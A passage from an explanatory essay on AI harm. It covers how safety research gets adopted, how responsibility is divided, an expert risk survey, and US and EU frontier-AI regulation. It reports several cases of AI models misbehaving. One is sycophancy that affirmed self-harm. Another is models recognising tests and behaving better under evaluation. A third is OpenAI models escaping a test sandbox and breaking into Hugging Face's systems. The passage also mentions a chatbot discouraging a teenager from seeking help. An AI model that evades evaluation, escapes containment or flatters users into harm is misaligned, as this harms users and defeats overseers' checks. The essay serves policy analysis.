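- Developers of open-weight models must do the same, and everyone who runs an old copy must replace it.
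- The company that sells a prescribing assistant built on the model must switch to the new version and check that its product still works.
- The hospital must install the update.
- Somebody with authority must deal with the companies that do nothing, and somebody must check those that claim to have acted.

The fix would miss much of the market even if most organisations did their part. If laboratories supplying 80% of the market adopted it, 80% of the companies building on their models followed, and 80% of those companies' hospital customers installed the update, it would reach only 51% of the market. A malfunction is also the favourable case, because everyone wants it fixed. If the fix were meant to prevent misuse, a criminal would look for a model without it.

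Strauss and colleagues report that papers from 2022 and 2023 had already examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The papers found that people tend to prefer flattering answers and that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic. Casper and Mindermann recount that in April 2025, OpenAI's tests still failed to catch excessive sycophancy in its GPT-4o model, which affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The early papers came from Anthropic, so the researchers did not lack money or access to models. They had not published a complete cure, but they had given a warning about what to test for, which OpenAI failed to apply in time.

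Protection against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is a clearer case in which methods exist but are not widely used. Casper and Mindermann call the science comparatively mature and say that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can easily strip out. Developers could share filters that remove such images from training data without losing much competitive advantage, since none of them benefits from having the images there. By one estimate, photorealistic AI videos that appear to show such abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, no doubt from a small base. Research is still needed on how to stop people from removing safeguards from open-weight models, but developers can adopt filters without waiting for it.

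### Research as a basis for rules

One could argue that safety researchers protect people mainly by changing what regulators and courts can require of companies, so voluntary adoption is the wrong measure of their work. A regulator cannot sensibly require a test that nobody has invented, and a company accused of carelessness can answer that no better precaution existed. That defense becomes much weaker once somebody publishes a workable precaution.

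Several priorities in the Singapore Consensus support the argument. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research saw one Claude model recognise tests so often that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A law that required such tests today could therefore produce reassuring results that are weak evidence of alignment. The same law would be worth having if models could not recognise the tests.

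The agenda also calls for studies of how much more a would-be attacker could do with a model than without it, and for thresholds for unacceptable risk. A regulator could require a model to fall below such a threshold before release. To study effects on mental health, the Consensus proposes real-world trials that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. It also lists hardware that would let a company or a state prove, without revealing its secrets, that it is keeping a commitment. Rival laboratories might use such hardware to check that they are all keeping an agreement to slow down.

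The reply is right but incomplete, because the value of research then depends on somebody using it. The Consensus accepts this. Its contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In 2026 they also made societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm, a separate research area, because incidents had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them.

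### What researchers ask of others

Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide tiered access to data on high-risk uses. A secure connection would provide privacy-protected usage logs, step-by-step records of what the system did, and a description of the model version. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. A researcher could then check, for example, whether wrong drug doses became more common after a particular update.

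Companies have a reason to refuse, since the same logs could be used against them in court. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for companies that share them, and compare it to the rules under which American banks report suspicious transactions. Those rules shield a bank from lawsuits over a report made in good faith. A similar rule for AI could protect a laboratory from lawsuits for handing over its logs and still leave it liable for the injuries they reveal. A broader immunity would give researchers data but limit injured patients' ability to seek compensation.

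In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, meaning protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies neither sue these researchers nor suspend their accounts, and that the researchers accept duties such as preserving users' privacy. To stop thieves or extortionists from claiming this protection by posing as researchers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rejects blanket immunity. Testers would have to follow disclosed rules and, if challenged, show afterwards that they had done so, which criminals are unlikely to be able to do.

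Companies could promise these protections without waiting for a law. In January 2026 the security firm HackerOne launched a shared standard for them (SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026)). But a voluntary standard protects researchers only at the companies that adopt it, which are probably not the ones that most need scrutiny. The Coalition therefore asks for laws on data access and for their enforcement, along with research money and computing infrastructure free from industry or state influence. Only a legislature can set a penalty for refusing access, and the research can be independent of the companies only if someone else funds it.

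## How responsibility can be divided

Laboratories and university researchers cannot prevent harm from AI on their own, but disputes about who else should act often stall because people mean different things by "responsible". A cloud company that denies responsibility for an attack may mean that it did not cause the attack, while its critics mean that the company could have stopped it, and both claims can be true.

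### Four grounds

One reason a party may have to act is that it contributes to the harm. Several parties can contribute to the same harm, to different degrees. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) notes that in some discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

People may also have to act because they can prevent a harm, even if they did nothing to cause it. Most people think, for example, that a swimmer who sees a child drowning should help. To prevent a harm, people need to know about the risk as well as have the power to act. According to Reed and colleagues, an organisation that uses an AI system may not know its risks because suppliers keep them quiet for commercial reasons, because suppliers are unaware of them, or because the risks arise only when parts from different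 suppliers work together.

But many people could prevent a given harm only at unreasonable expense. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi therefore looked for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply. If that party has to bear the cost of accidents, it has a reason to prevent those that are worth preventing. In the earlier hypothetical example, a security firm could spare hospitals and patients $10 million a year by spending $1 million on customer checks. Suppose the laboratory could prevent the same harm for $4 million by having staff review every request to check code, and the hospitals could do so for $12 million by rebuilding their networks. The firm is then the cheapest cost avoider, and the hospitals would spend more than they saved.

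The party that can prevent harm most cheaply need not act alone. Suppose a firm's checks would prevent $6 million of harm to hospitals, and better backups at the hospitals would prevent another $3 million for $1 million. Both measures would be worth having, provided the checks cost less than $6 million. The party best placed to act also need not always pay. A government could subsidise the backups if the hospitals couldn't afford them.

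Finally, some people have a duty to act because of the position they hold, such as regulators, doctors and a hospital's head of security. The duty comes from a law, a contract or a profession, and it applies even if they did nothing to create the danger. A regulator who ignores AI fraud has failed at the job, just as a judge who refuses to hear cases has. One expert in the survey described below thought it a mistake to hold regulators responsible for AI fraud, since that was like holding judges responsible for crime. This is correct if being responsible means having contributed to the harm.

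Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", while leaving the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. These criteria cover contribution and ability well but leave out cost. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that some companies that deal directly with customers, perhaps small ones, lack the power or access to fix the risks they inherit. Brown wants regulators to require channels through which these companies can get information from their suppliers and report problems to whoever can fix them.

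### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *What's my role* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, adds that some people may unfairly escape blame while others unfairly take it.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how responsibility for a machine learning system can be divided among several groups. One group defines the task and hands it to another, which may pick a ready-made model from a different company. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure such as average accuracy. If a medical model chosen this way works badly for a small subset of patients, nobody chose that result, and each group can show that its own decision was sensible.

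*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* identifies about 9,700 organisations in the supply chain from public documents alone, and private deals would add more. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw the questions in guidelines on responsible AI as outside their agency or capability. The sample is small, but the engineers may well have been right about the limits of their own roles. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the result of dividing work this way as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly redirect blame.

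An accident can become more likely when more firms are able to prevent it. Suppose a single safety check, which any of several firms could carry out for $1 million, would prevent an accident that would cost each of them $2 million. Every firm would rather pay for the check than suffer the accident, but would prefer that another firm paid. If the firms cannot coordinate and all reason alike, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when there is a 50% chance that none of the others will act. With two firms, each therefore fails to act half the time, and both fail 25% of the time. With five firms, each fails to act 84% of the time, and all five fail 42% of the time. Assigning the check to one firm in advance solves this, even if the choice of firm is arbitrary.

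The problem of many hands arises when several people each had some control over an outcome, and the remedy is to assign duties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004 arises when a machine acts in ways its maker could neither foresee nor control. Such a gap may be a reason not to release the machine.

Assigning each party a duty for its own component can still fail to prevent harm. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The levee failure led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to everything that produced it. Otherwise, each company may make its own product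 safer without much reducing the harm.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked specialists whom they hold responsible for AI risks. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025. They considered 24 risks and seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and affected people. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each risk.

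To estimate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as before, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. With these mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, while unemployment with inequality and the centralisation of power were at 11% each. The first two had been at about 21% without the mitigations.

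Each expert gave every actor one responsibility score per risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). General-purpose developers and governance bodies received median scores of 4 or 5 for most risks, and affected people received 2 or 3. On a separate scale for vulnerability, users and affected people received 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while infrastructure providers mostly received 2.

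Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicines show the same split, since passengers and patients bear the danger while engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent it. Those industries have binding standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, but for AI these are new or missing. The two groups the panel rated most responsible could also fail together, because competitive pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

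People could nominate themselves for the panel, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. About 79% of the panelists were from Europe or North America. Of those who gave an employer, only nine worked at a leading AI company and twelve in government, so the view that developers and governments should do the most came largely from people who worked for neither.

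The team kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" to one sentence to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget. One expert may therefore have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law, so it is hard to say which policies would lower a risk from 21% to 12%.

The probabilities are opinions, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's figures agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but agreement that loose is compatible with a true figure much closer to 1% than to 12%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a summary by one of the study's authors, wondered whether the numbers would change much if the question covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. The worry has some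 basis, since one panellist wrote that the environmental risk was already severe without AI. The 10% line therefore deserves little weight. The responsibility scores do not depend on it. The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible, but their agreement is not evidence of what would work.

### Why infrastructure providers scored low

Saeri and colleagues call the responsibility assigned to infrastructure providers "comparatively low" in one passage, but "moderate to high" across many risks in another, where they group them with deployers and users. Both descriptions could fit scores near the middle of the scale, but even those scores seem low for companies that can switch off the machines running a dangerous model.

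Part of the reason may be that the study combines obligation, capability and causal influence in one responsibility score. Suppose an expert rated a cloud company 2 for obligation, 5 for capability and 2 for causal influence, and a deployer 3 for each. Both would average 3, although the cloud company could do far more in an emergency. The study did not collect separate ratings for the three parts, so nobody can check how often similar scores concealed differences like this.

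The wording of each part probably lowered the scores, whereas mixing the parts would only have blurred them. Saeri and colleagues defined capability as having specialised skills and resources, which does not obviously include the power to refuse a customer. They defined obligation as a duty to lead or initiate efforts, which leaves out a company that should act when a regulator asks. They defined causal influence as causing or contributing to the harm, and a supplier of computing power is several steps away from the harm. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute causal influence to whoever allows the harm by failing to act, and a cloud company might have scored higher under that wording.

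The category also combined companies that supply computing power with companies that supply data, although the two have quite different powers. Some panellists also disagreed with each other. One could not see how to hold infrastructure providers responsible for anything without giving up privacy. Another replied, in effect, that these companies choose which models and checking tools their customers can get, and at what price. The first panellist's objection concerns the drawbacks of prevention, which none of the three parts measures. The low score is therefore poor evidence that infrastructure providers can do little.

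### A teenager in crisis

In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide told a US Senate hearing about his long conversations with ChatGPT. His father said the chatbot had discouraged his son from seeking his parents' help. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the service, but in many cases different companies do each. For example, a teenager in crisis might confide in a companion app that a small firm has built on a laboratory's model, and the app's replies might make the crisis worse.

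Both companies contributed to the harm. The teenager may have used the app in an unusual way, but the Knight essay notes that very long conversations can weaken a model's safety training, and that car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where a contract forbids it. The app's operator is most able to intervene, because it can read the conversation as it happens and bring in a trained person. The parents, and perhaps a doctor or a school, have a duty of care towards the child but may know nothing about the conversations.

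Which company can prevent the harm most cheaply depends on the fault. If a model's safeguards weaken after a hundred messages, the laboratory might fix them once for $5 million, while each app could add its own filter for $100,000. The laboratory's fix is cheaper overall once more than 50 apps use the model. But a laboratory cannot call a child's parents, so it makes sense to divide the duties. The laboratory would have to fix the model, and each app's operator would have to detect a crisis and alert someone who can look after the child, while taking care over what it discloses and to whom.

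### An attack with an altered open-weight model

If a developer publishes a model with safeguards, a stranger removes them and posts the altered copy, and a criminal uses that copy to attack a water company, all three have contributed to the attack. The developer can reply, though, that the other two made deliberate choices after the release. One of Saeri's panellists compared general-purpose models to knives, arguing that a manufacturer that had to prevent every stabbing would end up making blunt knives.

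The developer could have prevented the attack only before publishing the model, by testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards or by keeping the model closed. After publication, prevention falls mainly to the water company and its software suppliers, much as in the hospital case, though websites that host the altered copy can also take it down. Another panellist argued that responsibility for cyberattacks should rest with whoever controls the systems under attack and can repair them.

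The water company may also be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, since repairing a flaw protects it against anyone who would exploit that flaw, whichever model they use, whereas withholding the model would deprive all honest users of it. Withholding the model becomes the less costly option if it gives many attackers a new ability to attack thousands of targets that cannot afford repairs. The police and the national cybersecurity agency have the relevant official duties, but they may learn of the attack only after it has started.

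Saeri and colleagues argue that the panel was right to emphasize developers because action further downstream would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harms. This is a good reason to demand tests before release.

### Job losses without a wrongdoer

Suppose ten thousand companies replace their call-centre staff with chatbots over two years. None breaks the law, and each adds very little to national unemployment. The laboratories contributed by building the tool, and customers by choosing cheaper services. One panellist thought that the employer who adopted an automation tool had a duty to the displaced workers, but that its supplier had none, just as makers of solar panels have none to coal miners. This argument is persuasive for redundancy pay and retraining. But an employer that keeps all its staff while its rivals cut costs may lose its customers, and then the staff lose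 their jobs anyway.

Preventing the job losses may not be the right aim. If the chatbots save $40 million over two years and the workers lose $15 million in wages before they find new jobs, a ban would cost more than it protected. Fully compensating the workers would leave $25 million, minus administrative costs. The calculation changes if the workers never find comparable jobs, or if work was worth more to them than the wage. The severity scale in the Delphi study does not handle trade-offs between losses and wider gains well. One panellist noted that if a million software engineers each lost a year's salary of $100,000, it would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing.

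A legislature must respond to job losses from AI even if it had no part in causing them. The strongest reason is that looking after the public is its job. It can also tax the gains from AI, pay benefits and fund training across the whole economy, which no single employer can do.

### What makes a demand effective

Even a well-chosen party can ignore a vague request. An effective demand specifies who must act, what they must do, what evidence would show whether they did it, and what happens if they did not. Two hypothetical demands about teenagers and chatbots illustrate the difference.

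| | Vague demand | Precise demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Addressee** | AI companies | Each company that runs a chatbot with over a million users in the country |
| **Act** | Take young people's safety seriously | From July 1, 2027, connect any user who appears to be under 18 and in danger with trained staff within five minutes |
| **Evidence** | None | Each quarter, outside testers posing as teenagers hold 200 long conversations and publish the share of crises that the company missed |
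| **Consequence** | None | A company that misses more than 5% must close the service to minors until it passes a new test |

A company could answer the vague demand by adding a helpline number to its settings page, and nobody could prove that it had failed. Specifying only who must act and what they must do would not help much. Suppose trained staff cost $3 million a year. If the company doesn't have to provide evidence, it could save the money by leaving the night shift empty, and the public couldn't tell. If it has to provide evidence but faces no consequence, the public would learn about the empty shift, but the company may decide that a few bad headlines cost less than $3 million. The 2023 commitments to the White House named the companies and many of the acts but included no monitoring.

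The test also has to include enough conversations to provide reliable evidence. A company that actually misses one crisis in ten would pass the 200-conversation test less than 1% of the time, but it would pass a 20-conversation test 39% of the time.

Precise demands can also cause harm. A company that fears the penalty for missing an emergency might refer every sad teenager to its staff, who would then read many private conversations and respond more slowly to real emergencies. Testers should therefore count false alarms too. Someone must also have the power to impose the penalty, so a demand on a company usually requires a second demand on a regulator, court, insurer or large customer.

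## Government rules and powers

Governments can fine a laboratory, send in inspectors or take a model off the market, whether or not the laboratory agrees. As of December 2026, American states mainly use the mildest of these powers, while the federal government has used one of the harshest without a law written for that purpose.

### Six powers, from disclosure to prohibition

The hypothetical laboratory without rivals had a net gain of 0.5 from skipping its tests because it expected to bear so little of the harm to outsiders. A government can remove that gain in several ways.

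Disclosure is the mildest of these rules. A laboratory that must publish its tests has to admit when it ran none, and it will test if that admission would cost it more than 0.5 in lost customers, staff or investors. The rule is cheap to administer because officials need only check that the document exists. But this also means that a false document can pass, and that a laboratory whose customers don't care can publish an embarrassing one without changing what it does.

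Incident reports, filed after something has gone wrong, let other companies fix the same fault and give officials evidence for stricter rules. They may also help victims identify whom to sue, which raises the share of the harm's cost that the laboratory expects to pay. Officials must define in advance what counts as an incident. They then depend largely on the company to notice and report one, unless an employee or a victim tells them first.

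Mandatory testing removes a laboratory's choice about whether to test, provided that the expected fine exceeds the 0.5 the laboratory would gain by cheating. Officials also need to know which tests are informative, which is hard because some models behave better when they recognise a test. The EU's AI Act requires testing for the most capable models. California lets laboratories choose their own tests and requires them to publish a summary.

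Under licensing, a laboratory may not release a model until an official approves it. The laboratory therefore can't earn money from an untested model, and regulators don't have to catch it after the release. But officials must judge every model before the public has used it, and slow reviews delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Neither Congress nor the EU has passed a licensing law for general-purpose models. China's 2023 rules come closest, requiring providers of public chatbots that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register.

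Governments can use a power to halt a model during training or after release. To use it, officials need good evidence within days. They also need to know which machines run the model, so the power is nearly useless against an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US government has halted models through export controls.

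Under a ban, officials do not have to judge models one by one, but they must define what is banned and detect secret violations. The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Neither the Act nor any American statute bans training a model above a given level of ability.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law written for the most capable AI models, or frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have banned releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final law does not include that ban. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the governor's amendments brought the law close to California's, with largely identical scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal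 Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that nationwide as well, the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same models; developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of models that the Commission designates, or that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train |
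| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report incidents |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
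| **December 2026** | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

The EU places lighter duties, such as documentation and a summary of the training data, on all providers of general-purpose models. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and do not affect these duties. Illinois has passed a law similar to those of the other two states, but it also requires audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fall under the two mildest powers.

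The fines differ more than the duties do. A $1 million fine in California is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and about 26 minutes' revenue for one that earns $20 billion. The European maximum is roughly eleven days' revenue for any large company. California can fine repeated violations separately, and a public penalty would embarrass a laboratory, but the size of the fine alone would rarely change a decision about a release.

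California's law, SB 53, makes more sense as a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The report also says that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An incident in July 2026 shows how little the law required.

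### Who had to hear about the Hugging Face attack

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and was still checking whether the company had lost customers' data. The agent had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). As of July 24, neither company had given the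 exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026).

SB 53 was in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident to California. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether an escape from a sandbox fits. If it does, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, so by August 5 at the latest, counting from its own announcement. The report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services and been exempt from California's public-records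 law. SB 53 does not require a laboratory to warn the victim.

The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have passed by July 24, but the act was not yet in force, and its definition of an incident is close to California's. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, which puts the deadline at July 26 at the latest. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act covers models on the European market and that at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July because its power to do so began on August 2.

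Hugging Face, the victim, had the clearest duty to report the break-in. European data-protection law normally requires a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning that it has lost personal data, if the loss could harm anyone. OpenAI came forward and promised a technical report, but for five days investigators did not know whose system was responsible, and no AI law gave them a right to know. After this and similar incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that voluntary reporting was not enough and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and information about how companies use models internally.

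### Washington in 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which laboratories would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order set up the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not have imposed permits by order alone, because the courts would have blocked them without a statute.

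Ten days later the Commerce Department acted under export control law, which normally keeps sensitive technology from foreign countries and foreign nationals. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both Fable and the related Mythos model from all users, presumably because a company that sells over the internet cannot easily sort its users by nationality, and restored them on July 1. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

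Adam Conner, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, for the legal publication Lawfare). The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes his case at more length. Like a licensing office, the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. The order calls the scheme voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen the government take a rival's models off the market. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

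The label fits for those two companies in June and July. It is harder to tell how the system has worked since, because the administration finished the framework in August and has refused to publish it. The secrecy also distorts incentives, because a laboratory that can't test its model against a known standard gains more by staying on good terms with the White House. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly grants early access to only one political party before an election. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the action against Anthropic had more to do with the administration's long feud with the company than with the model. That is a guess about motives, but nobody can refute it without published reasons for the decision.

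The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a new AI law. In September 2024 it announced five cases over deceptive AI claims and schemes, including one against a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". If a laboratory breaks a published safety promise, the agency can argue that the laboratory deceived its customers, which makes such promises somewhat more enforceable. However, companies' lawyers may respond by advising them to promise less. The law also protects consumers first, so it is not clear that it would help a hospital that never bought the product.

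Congress rejected two attempts to override state AI laws. Trump then issued an executive order against them in December 2025 and proposed a federal standard in March 2026 (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months after this one, states were still passing more AI laws (Levy 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026) argues that fifty different sets of rules are costly and confusing, which is the case for a single federal rule. That argument is weak so far for frontier models, because New York deliberately copied California's law in its RAISE Act (Carnegie Endowment 2026).

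### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much stronger federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, organises it around five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, describes in some detail:

- Laboratories would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only when they sell it.
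- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run through a defined procedure.
- Evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the access of an employee, as bank examiners do in large banks.
- A laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, because it rewards a laboratory for making its models safer.

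Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, which seems right. It goes well beyond any law now in force in the United States.

The waiting period is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a new generation takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait lowers the number of generations from three a year to two. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait lowers it from twelve to four. No matter how fast the work becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, whereas a 14-day wait allows up to 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. A company in a race might well want a longer wait for everyone but not adopt it alone, for fear of falling behind.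 A law would also have to define what counts as a new model, or laboratories could avoid the wait by calling each one an update.

All five principles concern the companies that train models. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that developers neither can nor should do it alone. Limiting the speed of training would not protect a patient whose hospital already uses a poor prescribing assistant.

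### The case for prohibition

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but others want one. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now want to stop training new models entirely.

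The argument for a ban starts from the weakness of tests. A licensing office relies on test results, so if a model hides what it can do, the office will approve some models that it should refuse. Such errors are tolerable for most products because the authorities can recall a bad one, but not if a single mistake could be both enormous and permanent.

Whether a ban or licensing is better depends on how reliable the tests are and how likely disaster is, and nobody can measure either with much confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposed training run in fifty would end in a disaster costing $10 trillion, and that each of the others would bring society $30 billion. If the licensing office misses one dangerous run in five, the expected loss per proposal is $40 billion, which is more than the benefit, so a ban is better. If it misses one in ten, the expected loss is $20 billion, so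 licensing is better.

Amodei replies that authoritarian states would build the technology first, that its benefits are very large, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly objects that Amodei asserts the last claim more than he argues for it. The first claim is the more serious difficulty for a national ban, since other countries could still build dangerous AI if one country stopped alone. A ban on one narrow practice, such as letting AI build its successors without human involvement, would give up less, but officials would need to look inside laboratories to enforce it.

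### Four objections

Governments may not understand AI well enough to regulate it. Carnegie's report on SB 53 acknowledges that laboratories hold much of the expertise, and they keep hiring more experts. One of that report's 13 authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though another author went to the California office that receives incident reports. But governments would need only a small number of experts. If five laboratories each released four major models a year, and testing each model took eight people six weeks, the work would take 960 person-weeks, or about 22 full-time staff. Three resident evaluators at each laboratory would add 15. At $400,000 each, all 37 would cost under $15 million a year. The difficulty is recruiting them on government terms. In the meantime, governments can start using the milder powers, which need fewer experts.

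Legislation is also slow, as Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says of political institutions in general. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, criminals could by then download abilities that no model had when the legislators voted. The remedy is to grant a lasting power in law and let an agency update the details. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for this approach to the definition of a frontier model, which can easily cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

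American courts make that remedy harder. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to move a threshold. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that only a narrow path remains for federal rules on open-weight models. Yet the export controls came ten days after the June order, which shows that governments can act quickly when they already have a suitable power. This is a reason to draft a better power before the next emergency.

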